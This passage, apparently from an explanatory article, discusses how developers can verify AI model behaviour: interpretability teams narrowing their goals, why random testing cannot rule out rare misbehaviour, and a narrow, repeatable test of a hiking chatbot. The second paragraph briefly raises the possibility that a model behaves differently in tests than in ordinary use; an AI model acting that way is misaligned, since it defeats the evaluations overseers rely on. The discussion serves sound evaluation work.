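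A complete understanding of how a model works could support a claim that nothing is hidden. But the Google DeepMind team considers even a nearly complete understanding far out of reach, and has moved to more limited, practical goals. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models and now works mostly on safety problems it can affect within 18 months.

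Random testing is not enough to rule out rare behaviours. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million conversations, a developer would need about three million random conversations with no failures. A chatbot that misbehaves at that rate would still do so in about 1,000 of every billion conversations. The developer would also have to assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

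An assistant can help a developer certify a narrower claim. The developer could state that the chatbot never recommended bottled water when asked 300 new, randomly chosen questions about hiking, and therefore probably recommends it in fewer than 1% of its answers to such questions. Anyone can repeat that test. The claim would not cover skiing or the chatbot's other recommendations, and whoever decides whether to release the chatbot would have to judge how much those gaps matter.
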